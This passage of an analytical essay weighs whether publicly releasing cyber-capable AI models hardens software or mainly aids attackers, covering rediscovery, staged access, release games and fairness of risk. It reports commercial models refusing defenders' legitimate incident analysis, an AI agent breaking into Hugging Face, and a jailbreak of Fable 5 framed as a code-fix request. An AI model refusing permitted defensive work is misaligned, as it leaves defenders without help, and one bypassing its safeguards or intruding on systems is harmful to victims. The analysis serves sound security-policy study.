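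### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

The value of a repair also depends on *rediscovery*, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found.

The best-known estimate from before capable models comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND of more than 200 zero-days from a private group that built exploits and kept them secret. The flaws and their exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws.

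In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws that researchers had reported to the makers of browsers, phones and other software. They estimated a higher rate, with 15 to 20% of the flaws having at least two independent discoverers within a year. The RAND group presumably preferred flaws that others were unlikely to find, which would lower its rate. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't see rediscoveries by people who kept quiet, including other attackers.

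In the earlier example, Rescorla's condition required attackers to have at least an 83% chance of finding the flaw on their own. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, reaching that chance would take about 30 years, and much of the software would be out of use by then. On those figures, searching for obscure flaws looked like a poor way to protect people. If half of such flaws were instead rediscovered each year, attackers would reach 83% in less than three years.

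Anthropic now thinks that rediscovery has become much more common. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that the company is seeing this happen more often. Because Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, it will shorten the 90 days it gives maintainers to deal with flaws before it discloses them. From January 2027, they will normally have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update.

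This is useful evidence because the shorter deadlines make Anthropic's own work with maintainers harder. But neither the company nor the ledger gives a rate that can be compared with the estimates from 2017. The ledger listed 1,654 duplicates in November, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice. EconoTimes also warns against comparing the figure with the two "merged" entries in August, because the categories differ.

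Even a true rediscovery rate would show only what other people find, and most of them may be defenders. Evidence about attackers is scarcer. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and knows of two (0.45%) that attackers have exploited, one in the website publishing system Ghost and one in the file server Rejetto HFS. By comparison, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, found that attackers had exploited about 5% of the flaws published over roughly a decade. But the flaws Anthropic found have been public for only a few months, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

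VulnCheck takes the two exploited flaws as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number could equally be low because maintainers fixed the other 440 before attackers exploited them. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare these flaws with others of the same type and severity that people found by older methods and published in the same months. Even that comparison would leave out flaws that attackers would have discovered years later.

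The research group Epoch AI raised a related doubt in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence about Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If older models could have found most of the same flaws, attackers could have found them too, so the repairs are urgent. But defenders could also have found them without Mythos Preview, so the model deserves less credit for the protection.

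The jump in the ability to exploit flaws helps attackers directly. It helps defenders less directly, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real, as Arapov's comment suggests. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence only two months after Glasswing began, before the partners' largest figures came out, but more discoveries alone wouldn't change its conclusion. To test that conclusion, someone would need to run an older model on the same code with the same effort and count the flaws it missed.

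### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Repairs could also protect people by leaving noticeably fewer flaws for attackers to find. Researchers call this *depletion*, but Rescorla's data were inconclusive about whether it happens.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found a more hopeful pattern in OpenBSD. It traced 140 flaws through 15 versions and seven and a half years, and separated those in the code at the start of the study from those introduced later, because new flaws can hide a fall in the number of old ones. It found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported the old flaws declined. But progress was slow. Half the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

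A falling rate of discovery can also mean that people have run out of flaws they know how to find. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was already there when Ozment and Schechter were counting, so people had missed at least one flaw that a better tool could find. We can't tell from one flaw how many others remain.

Models are still getting better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic, their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But programmers also keep adding code, increasingly with AI, and The Hacker News cites a Veracode finding that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security weakness. A project can therefore repair hundreds of flaws a year and still have more at the end of the year than at the start.

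Two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. Suppose one team finds 300 flaws in a program and a second finds 100, of which 30 are already on the first team's list. That suggests the first team found 30% of the flaws within reach, so there are about 1,000 in total. Two teams using the same model would tend to find the same flaws, so their estimate would be too low. But they would still learn how much of what an attacker could find with that model the defenders had already found.

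When an attacker has many flaws to choose from, defenders need to repair nearly all of them. If an attacker could use any one of k flaws, and defenders have independently repaired each with probability q, the chance that they have repaired all of them is q^k. If q is 90%, defenders stop an attacker who has one usable flaw 90% of the time, an attacker with five about 59% of the time, and an attacker with 20 only 12% of the time. Raising q to 99% would stop the attacker with 20 flaws 82% of the time. The last repairs therefore prevent far more attacks than the early ones, a difference that is lost when every repair is counted equally.

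### Proving that a type of flaw is absent

One way to reach such high coverage is to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain type. This used to be too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. A computer checks every step of each proof, so maintainers don't have to trust the model's reasoning or argue about whether a finding is serious.

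The proofs support the hardening claim better than a list of discovered flaws does, because a correct proof also rules out flaws that nobody has found yet and that stronger models might otherwise find. But each proof covers only the property, program and conditions it specifies. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that certain test programs, which run one task at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An attacker might use a longer input, a different kind of flaw, or a program that combines the library with unproved code.

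Maintainers also have to update the proof when they change the code, and users still have to install the proved version. The 123 libraries show that it is now practical for defenders to rule out some types of flaw, but nobody has yet shown that attackers succeed less often against software that uses these libraries.

### What a stronger attacker can do to a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much less comforting result in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes attacks by two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

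The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down. The result is better evidence of what the models can do against unattended systems than of how often they would succeed against a well-staffed company.

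Astra's success still counts against the assumption that ordinary hardening will hold. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, and Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended one only in April. A company that tested its network with Sol in the summer could have concluded that it was safe, and been wrong by December. Defenders who had Astra before the attackers might have found and closed the routes it used, but the institute didn't test that. To do so, it could give one copy of the network to defenders with Astra for a month, leave another copy unchanged, and have fresh copies of the model attack both. If the attacks succeed only on the unchanged network, hardening with the same model works, at least under those conditions.

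### Data that would settle the matter

Outside the laboratory, losses from attacks would be the most direct evidence. A simple comparison of organisations that patched early with those that patched late would be misleading, because the early ones probably also train their staff better and keep better backups, so they would suffer fewer losses even if the patches did nothing.

Random assignment could remove this problem. Anthropic can't scan every project at once, so it could randomly choose which of several equally important projects to scan first, and later compare attacks on those projects with attacks on the rest. This wouldn't require anyone to withhold a known flaw. The groups should be made up of software projects rather than users, because different products often share code, so a repair made for one product's users can protect users of the others.

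Such a study would have to be large. Suppose attackers break into 2% of organisations a year through software flaws, and repairing flaws early lowers this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 11,000 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming break-ins at different organisations are independent. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June. Insurers might have enough customers, and they already record what attacks cost, but they would also need to know which flaw the attackers used and when the victim installed the patch.

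Anthropic could test part of the chain sooner with data it already has. Its ledger includes a hash, a code computed from the details of each finding. The company can publish the hash before it reveals the flaw, and anyone can later confirm that the details match. When investigators catch attackers using a previously unknown flaw in a project that Anthropic has scanned, the company could check whether the flaw was already on its list. If attackers used 50 such flaws in a year and 20 were on the list, Anthropic's search had found 40% of them, and prompt repairs could have closed only those 20.

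## Does the defensive gain require a general release?

Mozilla repaired 271 Firefox flaws with the help of a model unavailable to the public, and Glasswing's other partners also used restricted models. If their repairs prevent attacks, that is a good reason to give defenders such models. It is a reason for a general release only if releasing the model to everyone would prevent even more attacks.

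### What opening the model to everyone adds

In the invented example, a general release lets attackers add 30 units of harm a year while defenders prevent 12, so yearly harm rises from 100 units to 118. Suppose the developer instead gives the model only to vetted security teams and maintainers, who look after most of the important software and prevent 10 of the 12 units. If no attacker gets hold of the model, yearly harm falls to 90.

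Compared with defender-only access, a general release raises harm by 28 units a year, not 18. It brings in all the attackers but only the few defenders whom the programme had left out:

> extra harm = attackers' uplift − extra harm prevented by the added defenders = 30 − 2 = 28

The same correction applies in the strong hardening case, where defenders prevent 35 units and a general release lowers harm to 95. If vetted teams alone would have prevented 25 of those units, defender-only access would have lowered harm to 75. A developer could truthfully say that its general release had made the world safer, even though a narrower release would have made it safer still. The general release would be the safest option only if the defenders it added beyond the vetted teams prevented more than 30 units themselves.

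The offset claim also becomes harder to establish. If the other benefits are worth 40 units, general release is still better than defender-only access, but only by 12 units (40 − 28). If they are worth 25 units, general release is better than no release (25 − 18 = +7) but worse than defender-only access (25 − 28 = −3).

A developer can also combine the two by offering the public a version with strong safeguards and giving defenders one without them. In the last row of this table, the safeguards cut attackers' uplift to 4 units but also reduce other benefits by 3 units. The public version helps defenders outside the programme prevent only 1 unit.

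| Invented option | Attackers' uplift | Harm prevented | Yearly harm | Other benefits | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| General release | 30 | 12 | 118 | 40 | +22 |
| Defender-only access | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | +10 |
| Safeguarded public version and defender access | 4 | 11 | 93 | 37 | +44 |

The combination has the highest net value because it keeps most of the benefits and avoids most of the misuse. Nearly all of its defensive gain comes from the restricted version, so the case for the public version depends on the offset claim and on the safeguards. If attackers could bypass the safeguards completely, yearly harm would be 119.

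Assuming zero uplift for attackers under defender-only access is optimistic. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, reports of unauthorised access to Mythos appeared soon after Anthropic introduced it, and the US government later accused the company of letting China use it. If leaks gave attackers 10 units of uplift, the added harm would offset all the harm the vetted teams prevented.

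### Who received which abilities

Anthropic combined a general release with a restricted one on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing's partners. Both use the same underlying model, but only Fable has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that these switches affected fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests of exploitation and other offensive tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress, but the tests did not include attempts to evade them.

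The classifiers also catch requests that could be defensive, such as a request to search a program for flaws. A security team outside Glasswing that asked Fable to do this would get its answer from Opus 4.8, which it could use without the release. For this kind of work, the public release gave outside defenders almost nothing new.

Fable may have helped defenders less directly. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Faster programming could let companies replace old and vulnerable code sooner. But the flaws that Glasswing's partners found with Mythos are not evidence of any such gain, which has to be measured separately.

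Anthropic has since widened access to the restricted version through its October programme for vetted professionals, and kept the split when the 5.2 versions came out in November.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra mainly by task. It began releasing the model on 3 September. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reports that business users in the Daybreak programme received it first, with safeguards. Paying ChatGPT users were to get a version with additional safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, defenders could use the launch version to review code for security problems and write patches, but it would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit.

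At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to defenders in Daybreak Blue later. At launch, it promised looser safeguards "in the coming weeks" that would let defenders confirm that flaws were real and analyse malicious software.

| | Public version | Version for vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests | No cybersecurity classifiers, from the first day |
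| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Reviews and patches code, refuses to write exploits | Slightly earlier access; advanced work for a few testers first, with other defenders to follow |

Glasswing's partners had a large lead over the public from the start, while most of Daybreak's defenders began with a model close to the public one. OpenAI's approach gave ordinary programmers some defensive help that Fable's classifiers might have blocked. But it also held back working exploits, which defenders need because maintainers use them to decide whether a report is genuine.

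### The American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released the two models, the US government ordered it to immediately block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was concerned about Fable, the public version. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. But the order also covered Mythos 5, so it cut off defenders. More than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

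How much a defender lost depended on what else it could use. The order did not explicitly mention the older Mythos Preview, and heise online, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to it. Both companies may have lost little, because Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

Other organisations fared worse. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 but might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official reportedly said that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos. heise online lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access, but Techzine's *Small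 group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that it was invited to join Glasswing and then told that it no longer could.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 US institutions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban had covered defenders among America's international partners, and that this first group included none of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still arranging Mythos 5 access for the remaining Glasswing partners when it announced Fable's return.

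Nobody has published figures on how many repairs the suspension delayed. Two or three weeks is short compared with the months that many repairs take, so the direct loss may have been small. The executives' complaint is a good argument for restoring Mythos 5 but a much weaker one for restoring Fable, because security requests from Fable's users were already going to Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout the suspension.

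The suspension did expose a weakness in relying on a hosted model for defence. One order cut off every user within hours, and DW reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, whether defender or attacker, can keep using them whatever the provider or its government decides.

Amazon's discovery also shows how hard it is to separate defensive requests from offensive ones. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security teams do every day. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming and debugging more often, so outside defenders were left with a less useful public model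 than the one they received in June.

### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, treats the choice between general and defender-first release as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker.

1. The lab decides how many weeks to keep its new model from the attacker. It can release the model to both sides at once, give it to the defender first, or keep it from both.
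2. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender needs four steps, from finding the flaw to shipping a tested patch. The attacker needs only two, or one if it works from the shipped patch.
3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model the player has. With Mythos Preview, an attempt to build an exploit succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.6. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds.
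4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, and a shipped patch takes nine weeks to reach all users.
5. Both sides play as well as they can for 48 weeks. The lab then chooses the head start that gives the defender the best result, after subtracting a cost for each week that it withholds the model.

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs on average 1/0.31 weeks to find a flaw and 1/0.26 weeks to build an exploit, about 7.1 weeks in total. Similar calculations with the paper's other rates show why equal access can hurt the defender.

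| AI models in use | Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Average weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Attacker has Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

With GPT-4o, the defender usually finishes first. Better models speed up both sides but help the attacker more, partly because Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. In the third row, the attacker is about three weeks ahead. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone restores the defender's lead. Unlike the full game, these averages don't account for the attacker's option to study the patch or each side's choice of which flaw to work on.

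In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score, which mainly counts damage, improves only from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the frequency is 0.26 and the score is −9.47, a loss about 28% smaller than when both sides have Mythos Preview.

In a separate calculation with two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Attacks then occur at a frequency of 0.27, compared with 0.34 under immediate general release. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Because adding a second flaw doubles the result, a lab can't use it to decide how long to wait when defenders have thousands of flaws to repair. The result also depends on how much is lost by delaying general release, which nobody has measured. The researchers chose a value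 for which neither immediate release nor permanent restriction would be best.

The success rates are weak evidence too. The panel that estimated how often each step would succeed was five copies of GPT-5.1, which were given test results and roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. The researchers varied the rates according to how much the panel disagreed, and some head start remained best in 95% of the trials for Mythos Preview. But five copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

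The game's structure is more informative than its numbers. Unless the lab keeps the new model from both sides, the defender has it from the first day, so a general release never improves defence. The lab eventually opens the model only because withholding it is costly. The case for general release in this game therefore rests entirely on the offset claim, that the model's benefits justify the harm.

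That conclusion follows partly from treating all defenders as one player whom the lab can supply at once. The game also assumes that the attacker can't get a similar model elsewhere before this lab's release. Both assumptions may make restriction look better than it is.

### When restriction delays defenders more than attackers

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, also from July 2026, drops both assumptions. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way of getting a similar one. A government agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, train its own model on another model's answers or buy access through an intermediary. A volunteer maintainer usually can't do any of these things, so withholding the model may delay the maintainer longer than the attacker it was meant to stop.

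In the paper's main illustration, capable attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and defenders outside the restricted programme take about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. An open release would therefore have given a new ability to the remaining 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders.

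This does not show that releasing the model would be safer. Attackers may do more damage with the same ability than defenders can prevent, and casual attackers, who have almost no route to a substitute, would gain nearly the full benefit of an open release. Commey combines these effects in one measure of welfare:

> welfare = total over time of (benefits − harm) − irreversible loss

Later years count for less in the total. Benefits such as privacy have their own term. Defence affects the total only through the harm term, which depends on how far attackers' abilities exceed defenders' and on misuse by casual attackers. The irreversible loss is a separate term, counted once, for releasing weights that nobody can recall. Commey excludes ordinary misuse from it to avoid counting the same damage twice.

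Giving defenders the model first creates a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. The length of the head start on the calendar may say little about this. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

> μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

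Suppose defenders need two years on average, so μ is 0.5, and attackers need three months, so λ is 4. With a one-year head start, the chance is

> 0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11

Extending the head start indefinitely would raise its chance of success to only 1 in 9, because attackers usually find a substitute before defenders finish their repairs. Faster repairs would help far more. In Commey's main illustration, selected defenders need about five months to make repairs and attackers need about a year to find a substitute. A 168-day head start then succeeds about 58% of the time.

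Commey also compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each is best under some of them.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | Misuse is fairly high, but wide access helps defence | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Misuse is moderate and many independent defenders contribute | 43.6% |
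| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Misuse is very low | 6.8% |

The inputs are all illustrative, and the shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. A wider range of assumptions puts controlled access (32.3%) almost level with safeguarded open weights (33.4%). The paper offers little support for releasing a public hosted model like Fable 5 as a defensive measure, because it compares controlled access with downloadable weights. Fable's classifiers also block the abilities that the excluded defenders in Commey's paper lack.

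Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran into the problem in July 2026. An AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it had been testing. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model it ran on its own machines.

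This is good evidence that some defenders need help that hosted public models refuse to give. It doesn't show that every dangerous model should be downloadable, since an existing open model was good enough. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-hosted model ready for emergencies. Commey suggests providers could also create an emergency mode for identified responders. Axios reported in August that the leading models were often refusing requests from many defenders, so the problem wasn't limited to one incident.

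Defenders can also benefit from a restricted model without using it. Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced in July 2026, is meant to check flaws that people find with AI and report them to government and the operators of critical infrastructure. A hospital could receive a warning or a repair without employing its own security researchers. The announcement included no figures on repairs, so it is too early to tell how much this helps.

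A developer that cites defence as a reason for general release should therefore identify the defenders it would newly reach and explain why a larger access programme could not reach them. In the invented example, these defenders prevent 2 units of harm, while defender-only access prevents 10. If the programme can reach only a few large companies, the first figure could be much higher and the second would be correspondingly lower.

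### How quickly others catch up

How much a general release adds also depends on what people can already use. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that the risk of an open model has to be measured against that of its substitutes, which helped make marginal risk a standard idea in the debate about open models. They attributed both the benefits and the harms of these models to users being able to customise them and developers barely being able to monitor them.

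Anthropic used marginal risk to dispute the June suspension. It tested less capable models on the flaws from Amazon's report, and several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. This evidence suggests that the bypass gave attackers almost no capabilities they didn't already have.

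It gave defenders almost nothing either, so those flaws could not count as a benefit of the release. The test also covered only one bypass, which it showed to be nearly harmless. It did not measure what an attacker could do after removing all of Fable's safeguards.

Two groups have estimated how long downloadable substitutes for closed models take to arrive. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

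The best head start in *The Oracle's Gambit*, about five and a half months, is only a few weeks shorter than Epoch AI's gap, and it might be longer than the low end of the institute's range. A gap between test scores is also a poor guide to when attackers can act. A state might steal a model much sooner. A small criminal group might have to wait longer, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised processors.

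The gap limits how much harm a developer can prevent by withholding a model, because attackers can use an equally capable open model once one arrives. In the invented example, general release causes 28 more units of harm a year than defender-only access. If the open model arrives after six and a half months, withholding the developer's model from general release prevents about 15 units in total.

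The benefits of releasing early are temporary as well. At 40 units a year, people would gain about 22 units from six and a half months of earlier access, after which the open model would provide similar benefits. A short gap therefore doesn't by itself favour general release, because it reduces the benefits and the harms in roughly the same proportion.

Repairs are different because they can last. If vetted teams spend the six and a half months fixing flaws, attackers will find fewer of them when the open model arrives. General release could leave less time for this work. Anthropic blocks attempts to copy Fable's abilities partly because competitors could train similar models on its answers and release them without safeguards. If some of these attempts succeed, general release gives attackers access to the model and also brings forward the date on which they can download a similar one that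 nobody can switch off.

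## Can gains to some be set against harm to others?

Every figure for net value so far has come from adding up gains and losses, regardless of who gains and who loses. Many people would defend that method because they judge a decision by its *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For someone who reasons only in this way, an attack that defenders prevent is one more benefit, so the hardening claim and the offset claim are two parts of the same sum.

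### Two releases with the same net value

The arithmetic supports this view, since the main invented example has a net value of 22 units a year no matter how the developer classifies prevented harm. But a very different release can have the same net value.

| Invented release | Attackers' uplift | Harm prevented | Other benefits | Net value | Yearly harm | Net value if repairs prevent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
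| Main example | 30 | 12 | 40 | +22 | 118 | +10 |
| Complete hardening | 30 | 30 | 22 | +22 | 100 | −8 |

The developer in the main example has to explain to people who now face more attacks why other people's gains justify the release. If hardening is complete, total harm doesn't rise, so the developer has much less to explain.

The two releases also depend on different evidence. If the repairs turned out to have prevented no attacks, the main example would still be worthwhile, but the other release would do more harm than good. Different rules also apply, because defenders' work can help a release meet a fixed limit on harm and medical research can't.

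Someone who cares only about expected value can accept much of this. A total is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it, so it makes sense to make each estimate separately, and a fixed limit may be a useful precaution against wishful thinking. The remaining disagreement is over whether a large enough gain to one person always makes up for a harm to another, as the expected-value view holds.

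### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Economists have a well-known test for policies that help some people and hurt others. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, most twentieth-century economists gave up trying to add together different people's satisfactions because there was no accepted way to measure them. To avoid this problem, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off.

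Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. If bread buyers gained more than landowners lost, the repeal passed the test even if the landowners received no compensation. Kaldor considered the decision to compensate them a political question.

The main example also passes the test, because the people who gain 40 units could give 18 to the victims of the extra attacks and keep 22. One argument for the test is that a society could hardly change anything if it needed every loser to agree. Another is that people who lose from one decision may gain from the next.

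Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, saw some merit in the argument that people should allow for the losses that ordinary inventions cause. That argument reasonably covers a translation agency that loses customers to better software, but not a hospital that criminals attack, because the hospital hasn't lost to a better product.

But Hicks was uneasy about leaving compensation out. Past reforms had usually gone ahead without it and left "a roll of victims", which gave even sound policies a bad name. Hicks wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, including the cost of the plan itself. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), the economist Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, arguing that compensation should count only if it is actually paid.

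The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. A change that increases one good and reduces another can pass the test, and reversing it afterwards can pass too. Scitovsky's remedy was to test both the change and its reversal. A developer that relied on the test would need to do the same for a release that brings more medical research and less security.

Analysts who measure gains and losses in money often value a benefit by what people would pay for it. Hansson (2010) points out in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* that this gives richer people more influence unless the analyst corrects for income. Without that correction, a bank's convenience could outweigh a rural clinic's safety simply because the bank has more money.

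A developer could avoid much of the dispute by actually compensating the people its release harmed, but it would have trouble identifying them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, five because of the chemical, and nobody can tell which five. Likewise, if a release raises yearly harm from 100 units to 118, many victims can't tell whether they would have suffered anyway. A fund could solve this problem by paying every victim about 15% of their loss, which would total the full 18 units of added harm, but it could not compensate anyone who had died.

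### What a developer owes the person at risk

Hansson objects that adding up all gains and losses treats people as mere carriers of them. A polluting factory in Sweden, for example, might bring the whole country economic benefits that outweigh the damage to health, while its neighbours bear all the damage and receive only a small share of the benefits. A standard risk-benefit analysis would approve the factory without considering how the benefits and damage are distributed.

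Hansson's alternative starts from a right not to have others put one's health or property at risk. The right can't be absolute, because every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. Ignoring risks below a set probability doesn't work well either. The philosopher Robert Nozick noted that a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights offers no natural place to set that threshold. So Hansson looks for the conditions that override the right.

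Requiring only that someone gain more than the victim loses would bring back the factory problem. Requiring that the person at risk gain more than they lose would stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. For example, two people may each drive near the other, or each may live beside a factory that makes something the other uses. The whole system of exchanges must benefit everyone in it, but a society could meet that condition while giving one class all the dangerous jobs and only a tiny share of the rewards.

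Hansson's final proposal is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Under this proposal, a developer must give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, and not just show that the risk is worth taking in general.

Drug approval is an imperfect analogy for an AI release because patients who take a drug hope to benefit from it themselves, can ask a doctor about its dangers, and can often stop taking it. A hospital has none of those choices when criminals attack it with a model it never used. If its patients suffer, they gain little from the same model helping a software company write code faster.

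The hospital may still gain indirectly. Its suppliers may have used the model to fix their software, and its doctors may eventually prescribe treatments that researchers found using the model. Suppose the people at risk of attack receive 5 of the 40 units of other benefits in the main example, and everyone else receives 35.

| Invented case | People at risk of attack | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
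| Main example | 5 − 18 = −13 | +35 | +22 |
| Strong hardening | 5 + 5 = +10 | +35 | +45 |
| Main example, with 15 units of compensation | −13 + 15 = +2 | 35 − 15 = +20 | +22 |

All three cases have a positive total, so simply adding gains and losses favours each one. By itself, the main example fails Hansson's test because the people at risk lose. Strong hardening helps because repairs mostly benefit the people attackers threaten. Compensation can also turn these people's loss into a gain, but it may not be equitable for them to gain 2 units while everyone else gains 20.

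According to Hansson, cost-benefit analysts have two answers to complaints about fairness. They can put a price on inequality and include it in the sum, or treat the sum as only one of several inputs to a decision. Hansson remarks that people cite such all-inclusive analyses to defend the method much more often than they perform them. The second answer is more convincing, but a developer that accepts it can't justify a release just by reporting a positive total.

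Hansson calls the rule about equitable systems preliminary, and it leaves much open, including how widely to draw the "system". A developer could argue that the hospital already benefits from AI as a whole, much as a pedestrian benefits from roads. Sam Altman makes a similar case for accepting some harm in exchange for broad access to AI. But if the benefits of all AI can justify any particular release, they can also justify a careless one that the hospital would be better off without. The developer needs to explain why a system that permits this release is better for the hospital than one that forbids or delays it.

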